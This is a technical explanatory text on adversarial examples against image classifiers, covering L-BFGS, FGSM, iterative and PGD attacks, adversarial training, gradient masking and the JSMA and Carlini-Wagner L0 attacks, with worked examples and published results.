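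The strongest weight decay more than doubled the distance for the linear models, but it also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Halving all of a linear model's weights and constants halves both the score and the norm of the weights, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Weight decay must therefore have increased the distance by changing the weights' relative sizes. Accuracy gave little protection. The network with 100 units per layer made less than a quarter as many test errors as the least penalised linear model, but it was slightly easier to fool.

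Small differences in this table mean little. Szegedy and colleagues do not explain how they chose the target labels, and that choice can affect the average far more than most of the differences between these models. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on their own MNIST network, the average L2 distance was 1.94 for the easiest target and 6.03 for the hardest. It is also unclear whether the averages include images that a model already got wrong, which made up 21 per cent of the training images for the linear model with the strongest weight decay.

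In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) repeated the attack on a network with 200 units per hidden layer. The average distortion over 900 adversarial examples was 0.089, equivalent to an L2 distance of 2.5, compared with 0.065 in the original experiment. Differences in training, targets or solver settings could each explain the gap.

The change to each pixel was much smaller on photographs than on MNIST images. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues report an average of 0.006508 over 64 randomly chosen images, which is about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white and roughly a ninth of the figure for the smaller MNIST network. But a photograph has far more values than an MNIST image, so the L2 distance at 224 × 224 pixels is about 2.5, compared with 1.62 for MNIST. Which network looks easier to fool therefore depends on whether the change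 is averaged over pixels. For VGG16, a later photograph classifier, Bell measured an average of 0.0107 over 112 examples.

Saving the image may undo changes this small. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that rounding each pixel to 8 bits can sometimes defeat the attack, because it looks for the smallest perturbation and leaves no margin. Carlini and Wagner also round their images, and when rounding breaks an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

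### Random noise of the same size

Szegedy and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the images, to check whether any change of this size would cause errors. In one experiment, they trained three networks on halves of the MNIST training set. The networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1 per cent of unaltered test images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rate to between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent, while adversarial perturbations of about the same size (0.058 to 0.062) raised it to 100 per cent. Perturbations made for one network also fooled the other two, though much less often.

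Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, five times the average adversarial change, made the network with 100 units per layer misclassify only 5 per cent of the training images. With a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

Most of the noise cancels out, as it does in a linear model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an L2 length of about 8.4 on an MNIST image but typically moves the image only 0.3 in any one direction. The closest boundary the attack found was 1.62 away on average.

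Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial examples were isolated points by adding noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three models. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all of the images lost their adversarial labels. Adversarial images therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points, although the correct labels of the original images were even more stable under noise.

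### The cost of the search

Each value of c requires a separate minimisation, and each step of a minimisation requires at least one gradient. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 steps per value, so a search over ten values could need 1,500 gradients or more for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a 2015 laptop to compare the attack's running time with those of their own DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. The last two columns of the table give the perturbation's L2 length divided by the image's.

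| Network | L-BFGS | DeepFool | Sign method | Length, L-BFGS | Length, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | over 2 s | 0.05 s | 0.01 s | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LeNet, MNIST | over 4 s | 0.11 s | 0.02 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | over 7 s | 0.22 s | 0.05 s | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | over 50 s | 1.1 s | 0.18 s | 0.024 | 0.023 |

L-BFGS was the slowest attack, yet its perturbations were 4 to 30 per cent larger than DeepFool's, so they were not the smallest possible for an untargeted attack. Part of the difference may arise because L-BFGS was targeted and DeepFool was not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet and say the method is too slow for large datasets.

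The delay mattered most to researchers who wanted to train networks on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with a small MNIST network, mixing in a pool of examples that they kept replacing as the network changed. The test error fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight decay alone and about 1.3 per cent for dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers, which took more computation. At two seconds per image, L-BFGS takes 33 hours to attack all 60,000 MNIST training images once, compared with ten minutes for the sign method at 0.01 seconds per image, and the examples go out of date as training continues. Goodfellow and colleagues say that the time L-BFGS needed made such training impractical and had kept researchers from experimenting with it widely.

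## Why does the fast gradient sign method change every feature by the same amount?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the long search of the L-BFGS attack with a single step, which needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss as linear near the original input x:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + r·∇loss(x, y)

Here y is the correct label, and ∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The attacker wants the second term to be as large as possible, but may change no feature by more than ε. As with a linear score, the best perturbation moves every feature by the full limit, here in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

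r = ε · sign(∇loss(x, y))

If the gradient is (0.8, −0.02, 0.3) and ε is 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.08 + 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.112. The second feature contributes almost nothing, but changing it doesn't increase the L-infinity distance, which depends only on the largest change. A feature changes by less than ε only if its gradient is exactly zero, which leaves it unchanged, or if it is a pixel that reaches the end of its range (0 or 1) first.

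In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the label t that she wants, so the sign flips:

r = −ε · sign(∇loss(x, t))

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sets the target label t to the label with the lowest predicted probability or to a random label. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

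### The argument from sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues chose L-infinity because a classifier should not respond to changes too small for a sensor or file format to record, however many pixels they affect. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about one pixel level on GoogLeNet's input scale, was enough to change the network's label for a photograph.

Goodfellow et al. (2015) used an ε of 0.25 in their MNIST experiments, or about 64 of the 256 gray levels, which is too large to justify by sensor precision. They defend this value by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of L-infinity reasonable but arbitrary. Under this norm, changing one corner pixel by ε counts as just as large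 a change as changing every pixel by ε, although people perceive the two very differently.

### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·g)), where g = w·x + b is the score. Its gradient with respect to x is −y·w times a positive number, so for a given label its signs are the same at every input. The FGSM step therefore lowers y·g as much as the limit on each feature's change allows. The loss is curved, but it rises whenever y·g falls, so the same step also increases the loss the most.

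With ten classes, the step only approximates the perturbation that most increases the loss, even for a linear model. The loss depends on several differences between logits, and one perturbation usually cannot make all of them as unfavorable to the correct class as possible. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the input changes.

The table gives the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues measured. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

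| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without attack) | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 7, about four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues found with L-BFGS for their two MNIST networks with hidden layers.

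Averaging several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1 per cent of adversarial examples when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9 per cent when it used the gradient of only one member.

### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nearly linear behaviour makes adversarial examples possible in deep networks, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested strong nonlinearity. Designers favour nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. If whole networks also behave this way, tiny changes add up as they do in a linear model, and a crude linear attack should fool them, as FGSM does. Adversarial examples should also fill wide regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the sign direction, a maxout network's logits varied with ε in nearly straight segments,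 and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, if different networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. When an adversarial example fooled both a maxout network and a shallow softmax model, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, chose the same wrong label as the maxout network on 54.3 per cent of the examples that fooled both.

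Tanay and Griffin object that if weights and pixels keep their typical sizes, the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of features, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. To make the SVM misclassify 99 per cent of the test images, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. But when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs, deep networks became more sensitive, so the effect of adding features seems to depend on the model.

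Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, which a person would also see. This shows that linearity and 10,000 features are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. This can happen along directions in which the data hardly vary.

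Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, and they computed exactly where the pieces begin and end on the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent on average. They conclude that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The results do show that the linear approximation predicts the loss poorly, but FGSM can succeed without an accurate prediction if enough of the gradient's signs stay correct.

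Another finding is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. A small gradient may be protecting them, since it limits the effect of a perturbation however linear the function is. The explanation is more plausible as a claim about the size of the gradient than as a claim that networks are too linear.

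Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found in experiments that linearity had a stronger effect when combined with the requirement that the output probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes at least part of the problem to networks representing more concepts than they have neurons. The representations overlap, so an attacker can influence one concept by altering others. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a CIFAR-10 class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so every image has members of every class nearby. They also object that linearity does not easily explain why attacks with many steps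 work better than FGSM.

### Overshooting, and the iterative method

A single step can fail if the loss curves within the limit ε. Suppose the score is 25(r − 0.1)² − 0.05, where r is the change to one feature and a positive score means the correct label. At r = 0 the score is 0.2 and its slope is −5, so the attacker increases r by ε. With ε = 0.1, the score falls to −0.05 and the label changes. With ε = 0.25, the step goes past the region where the score is negative, and the score rises to about 0.51, so the label stays correct.

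The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, then xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇loss(xₖ, y)))

The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The step size α was one grey level out of 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

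For example, suppose an attacker wants to lower the score 0.1 − r₁ − 0.1r₂ + 10r₁r₂ and can change each feature by at most 0.2. The gradient at the start is (−1, −0.1), so FGSM raises both features by 0.2, but this increases the score from 0.1 to 0.28. The table shows what happens with steps of 0.05.

| Step | Gradient of the score before the step | Perturbation after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
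| 1 | (−1, −0.1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0.10, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.9) | (0.15, −0.05) | −0.12 |
| 4 | (−1.5, 1.4) | (0.20, −0.10) | −0.29 |
| 5 | (−2, 1.9) | (0.20, −0.15) | −0.385 |
| 6 | (−2.5, 1.9) | (0.20, −0.20) | −0.48 |

After the first step, the second entry of the gradient is positive, so the attack starts to lower that feature. In the fifth step, the first feature would rise to 0.25, but clipping returns it to 0.20. The final score is the lowest possible within the limit.

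In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues compared a one-step attack with a multi-step attack on Inception v3, a network that labels 78 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Both attacks targeted the least likely label, and ε was measured in grey levels.

| Accuracy under attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
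| Iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack could never become weaker as ε grows. Accuracy must therefore rise from 27.2 to 29.5 per cent because the single step misses perturbations that work.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one problem:

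minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + r, y) over all r with largest change ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The attacker solves the inner problem, which is the budget form, and training solves the outer one. The attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input back to the nearest permitted point after each step. With an L-infinity limit, this projection is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method.

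They added a random start. The attacker first moves to a random point within the limit and then takes her steps. She can repeat this from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss. In the two-feature example, a start at (−0.1, 0.15) leads to (−0.2, 0.2), where the score is only −0.12. A second start may lead to the better score of −0.48.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge isolated points with a much higher loss may exist.

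Single-step attacks can therefore make a network seem more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, with seven steps of 2 grey levels and ε = 8. It labelled 56.1 per cent of images correctly under FGSM, but 45.8 per cent under PGD with 20 steps. They trained an MNIST network similarly and attacked it with ε = 0.3 and PGD steps of 0.01. Its accuracy was 95.6 per cent under FGSM, 93.2 per cent after one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3 per cent against the best of 20 runs of 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues also criticise Shaham and colleagues' report of 70 per cent accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, because an attacker with a limit of just over 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then recognise it.

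### Training on FGSM examples

The speed of FGSM made adversarial training practical. At each update, Goodfellow and colleagues computed new adversarial examples for the current network and minimised

0.5 · loss(x, y) + 0.5 · loss(x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)), y)

For a maxout network on MNIST, adversarial training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel still had an error of 86.2 per cent on these examples. Adversarial training also reduced the error on unaltered test images from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and to an average of 0.78 per cent with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training.

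For logistic regression, the loss under the worst perturbation has an exact formula. That perturbation is −εy · sign(w), which changes the score g by −εy‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Because y² = 1, the exponent −y·g rises by ε‖w‖₁ for both labels, and the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y·g))

Goodfellow and colleagues instead print the exponent as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b). This is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it. Suppose y = −1, g = −1, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 7. Without an attack, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.31. The attack raises the score to −0.3, so the loss should be 0.55. The printed formula gives 0.17, which cannot be the worst-case loss because it is lower than the loss without an attack. The error seems to come from their statement that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which holds only for y = 1. Their general formula for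 FGSM gives the correct sign for both labels, so the mistake need not have affected the experiments.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an L1 penalty on the weights, but it is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin. An ordinary L1 penalty stays in force however wide the margin is. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on a maxout network's first layer left the training error above 5 per cent, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

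### Gradient masking

The error of 17.9 per cent measures resistance only to FGSM, and another result suggests that it is too optimistic. Adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than examples made with the trained network's own gradient. An attacker who knows a network's gradient should do better than one who uses a different network's gradient.

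Kurakin and colleagues found a much larger gap on ImageNet. After training on single-step examples, their network labelled 73.9 per cent of images correctly under a single-step attack with ε = 16, but 1.5 per cent under the iterative version. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training can reduce the loss on single-step examples either by making the network robust or by making the loss curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to which changes increase the loss. The second outcome is called gradient masking.

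A small random step before the gradient step avoids much of the masking. At the same total ε, adding this step raised the error of an Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, but *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start weakened single-step attacks and made little difference to PGD with many steps.

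FGSM also uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They noticed it because their network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, and they recommend using the network's predicted label instead. According to *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), label leaking can occur even with the predicted label, because after single-step training a small step in the FGSM direction may lower the loss.

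### Fast adversarial training

PGD training avoids most of these problems, but it needs several gradients for each update, so researchers still use single-step attacks in fast adversarial training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods under the same training settings. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks that has become a standard test of robustness.

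| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| NuAT (single step, with a penalty on inconsistent outputs) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

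Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. NuAT clearly beats plain PGD, but the single-step methods also average their weights over the course of training, so the last row is a fairer comparison. NuAT comes within half a percentage point of that row in less than half the time.

The result for plain FGSM does not reflect a failure that can occur if training continues, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training. With further training, the network can suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that random starts can prevent this, but random starts do not always work.

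Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse, in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within a single pass through the training data. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, the fall took 75 batches. Pan found that the weights had drifted in a direction that barely changed the training loss, while a running average of the weights stayed robust, so he reset the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped on a held-out set of images. Combined with a single-step method that penalises inconsistent outputs, this prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost the same as PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it beat PGD training by 0.25 percentage points with about half the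 computation.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes instead that the network learns to treat the single-step perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden patterns that attackers plant in training data. The two explanations may be compatible, since Pan describes how the weights move and this paper describes what the network learns.

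## How does the Jacobian-based saliency map attack change only a few features?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few features, each by as much as possible, whereas FGSM changes every feature a little. Papernot and colleagues expected this to suit inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images. They state the problem in the targeted minimum-distance form but don't specify a norm, so JSMA is an L0 attack because of its algorithm. The algorithm changes two features at a time and stops when the network outputs the target label. This tends to keep the number of changed features small, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest number.

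### From the Jacobian to a score

Each step begins by computing the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class's output with respect to every feature. For a network that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it layer by layer from the input to the output. The Jacobian has a separate entry for each class, whereas the loss gradient used by FGSM combines the classes into one number per feature.

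The small network that computes a logical AND shows why these derivatives help. Between (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43), its output rises with an average slope of 14 in the second input, while near (1, 0) the slope is small. An attacker who knows the slopes can tell that an input near (1, 0.4) is easy to attack by changing the second feature.

The saliency map turns the Jacobian into one score per feature. Let α be the derivative of the target class's output with respect to that feature, and let β be the sum of the corresponding derivatives for all the other classes. The score is α·|β| if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. A feature therefore scores above zero only if raising it would raise the target's output and lower the sum of the other outputs, although one of those may still rise. A second map, for lowering features, reverses both sign conditions.

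Few features meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of features, using the sum of their α values and the sum of their β values. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first fails alone because its β is positive, and the second because its α is negative, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

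The attack then raises both pixels by 1, which sets them to the maximum because pixel values run from 0 to 1. It removes them from the search and never undoes the change. Smaller steps changed more pixels in the researchers' tests. The attack recomputes the Jacobian and repeats the process until it reaches the target label, runs out of pixels or reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels. The cap in the main experiments was 14.5 per cent of the pixels, which allows 56 steps and 112 changed pixels. A higher cap hardly improved the success rate.

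### A selection step by hand

Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0. The logits are 7 for the current label, 0 for the target and −3 for a third label. The table gives the derivatives of the logits.

| Pixel | Current label | Target | Third label | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

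Only pixels 3 and 4 meet both conditions alone. The pairs score as follows:

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | −5 | 15 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −7 | 7 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

The attack picks pixels 1 and 2, neither of which qualifies alone. If the logits were linear, setting both pixels to 1 would lower the current label's logit to 4 and raise the target's to 3, so the predicted label would stay the same. The next step would change pixels 3 and 4 and reach the target, with four pixels changed in total.

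Changing only pixels 2 and 3 would have been enough. Setting both to 1 lowers the current label's score to 0 and raises the target's to 1, which is also above the third label's −3. JSMA misses this pair because its saliency score is a product that includes the third label, even though the target only has to overtake the current label here.

The score also does not account for how much a pixel's value can still increase, although a pixel already close to 1 can add little to the target's logit.

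### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network that labelled 99.41 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network mislabel each one as each of the nine other digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10 per cent succeeded, and each took less than a second. The successful attacks changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

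When the attack lowered pixel values instead, only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts succeeded. The researchers suggest that this removes information the network needs to recognise a digit. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so few pixels can be lowered.

The attack had the most trouble producing 1s and 7s and the least producing 0s, 8s and 9s, which fits the fact that it can only add ink. To predict such differences before an attack, Papernot and colleagues define an "adversarial distance", which is 1 minus the share of features with a nonzero score in the first step. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the size of a perturbation. They computed it using pairs of features. In the four-pixel example, four of the six pairs have nonzero scores, so the distance is 0.33.

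The researchers also recruited 349 people online to check whether the altered images still looked like the original digits. Participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They identified 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. They were right about 90 per cent of the time when up to 14.29 per cent of the pixels (112 pixels) were changed, and 71 per cent of the time when more were changed. When each altered pixel changed by at most 0.7 instead of 1, people did about as well as on the originals.

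The average successful attack is well inside the 112-pixel limit, so most of the altered images probably kept their meaning. Papernot and colleagues also conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but white specks on a black background are easy to see, and the study did not test whether people noticed them. Participants only had to read the digits.

The success rate also depends on how well the network was trained. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) trained a LeNet to 99.98 per cent accuracy on its training images, compared with 98.93 per cent for the original network. With the same cap, JSMA succeeded on 87.3 per cent of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. On a second, less accurate network, it succeeded on 96.7 per cent, close to the original result.

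### Logits or probabilities?

Later papers disagree about which outputs the original attack differentiates. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) presents the version that uses softmax probabilities as the original and credits the logit version to Carlini and Wagner. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reverses these attributions.

In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues define the saliency map on the class probabilities, but their experiments use the logits, the ten outputs just before the softmax. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivatives and that the logits gave better results. According to Carlini and Wagner, who confirmed this with Papernot and colleagues, the group switched to probabilities when they tested defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner call the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

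The two share a formula but work differently. Probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined. β therefore equals −α, and the score is α². The second condition is then redundant, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest α. The pair with values of 5 and 0.1 in the example above could not occur, because the two numbers would have to cancel out.

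In the four-pixel example, the derivatives of the target's probability are about 0.0018, 0.0036, 0.0036 and 0.0018. JSMA-F therefore picks pixels 2 and 3, the pair that reaches the target in one step. Increasing these two pixels also lowers the cross-entropy for the target fastest, so JSMA-F is close to a targeted FGSM step restricted to two features.

JSMA-Z treats a change in any logit as equally important. Carlini and Wagner point out that it will not raise a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit if doing so also adds 15 to the least likely class's logit, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. In their tests, JSMA-F needed fewer changes than JSMA-Z on MNIST (45 against 56 on average) but more on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58).

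On distilled networks, JSMA-F fails because the softmax gradients round to zero. Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA-Z fails too, but Wiyatno and Xu used it to fool a distilled MNIST network on every image, compared with 0.1 per cent of images for JSMA-F. Wiyatno and Xu put no limit on the number of steps and counted only the easiest target for each image.

### The cost of searching pairs

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. The ImageNet photographs that Carlini and Wagner used have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. They estimated that searching all pairs would take 2^36, or about 69 billion, operations per step, a figure that counts each pair in both orders. Without the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply, so they list it as failing on every ImageNet image.

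That entry is misleading for JSMA-F. Its best pair consists of the two best single pixels, so the attacker can find it in one pass through the 268,203 derivatives. The entry is 0 per cent because the search required too much computation to run, so it does not show that JSMA-F would fail on large images.

*Adversarial-Playground* (2017) speeds up the logit version by requiring one pixel of each pair to be among the k pixels with the largest derivatives, for a small k. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its square. This version fooled the network about as often as the original and could take half the time.

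### Shrinking the set of pixels

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more. The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it from one pixel after another:

1. Run an L2 attack that may change only the permitted pixels.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering the attack's loss, by multiplying the change by the gradient at the new image.
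3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

The published rule selects the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change. "Smallest" must mean the smallest reduction in the loss, because the pixels that reduce the loss most have the most negative raw products.

For the linear model with weights (4, 2, −1) and a score of 3.5 at (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), the attack first finds the best L2 perturbation, (−0.667, −0.333, 0.167). The changes to the three features lower the score by 2.67, 0.67 and 0.17. The third contributes least, so the attack fixes that feature at its original value and runs again, which gives (−0.7, −0.35, 0), with contributions of 2.8 and 0.7. It then fixes the second feature and gets (−0.875, 0, 0). Fixing the first feature as well would leave nothing to change, so the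 attack ends with one changed feature, which is the true minimum.

On a neural network, the attack may not find the smallest possible set of pixels to change, because it never releases a pixel once it has fixed it. Each L2 run starts from the previous solution to save time. Choosing which pixel to fix by the smallest change alone, without the gradient, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

The table shows the average number of changed pixels that Carlini and Wagner report for the first 1,000 test images of each dataset.

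| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 13 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 110 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 58 |

All the attacks succeeded every time, except JSMA-Z with the hardest MNIST target (98 per cent). JSMA's averages are higher than the 32 pixels in the original paper partly because Carlini and Wagner didn't limit how many pixels it could change. The original experiment counted images that needed more than 112 pixels as failures and left them out of the average, whereas Carlini and Wagner's averages include them.

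The comparison still favours the Carlini-Wagner attack because it can set pixels to any value, while JSMA can only raise them to the maximum. So the gap in results doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from shrinking the set of pixels to change instead of growing it. The Carlini-Wagner attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised version of JSMA, and its changes to MNIST digits were still visible.

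On ImageNet, it reached a random target label every time, changing an average of 410 pixels, or about 0.5 per cent of the image. When the target was the least likely label, it had to change 5,200.

Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on an entirely black image and could recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their attack, none of the digits were recognisable. The resemblance therefore came at least partly from JSMA's unnecessary changes, and it may not show what the network has learned about each digit.

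### Improved versions of JSMA

Most later versions keep the greedy search and change the score. Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target or a direction. Their Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class, for both raising and lowering the pixels, and makes the best change. On one MNIST network, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for JSMA-F with the easiest target. On CIFAR-10 it did worse, with 19.1 against 15.5, so a wider choice at each step does not always give a better final result.

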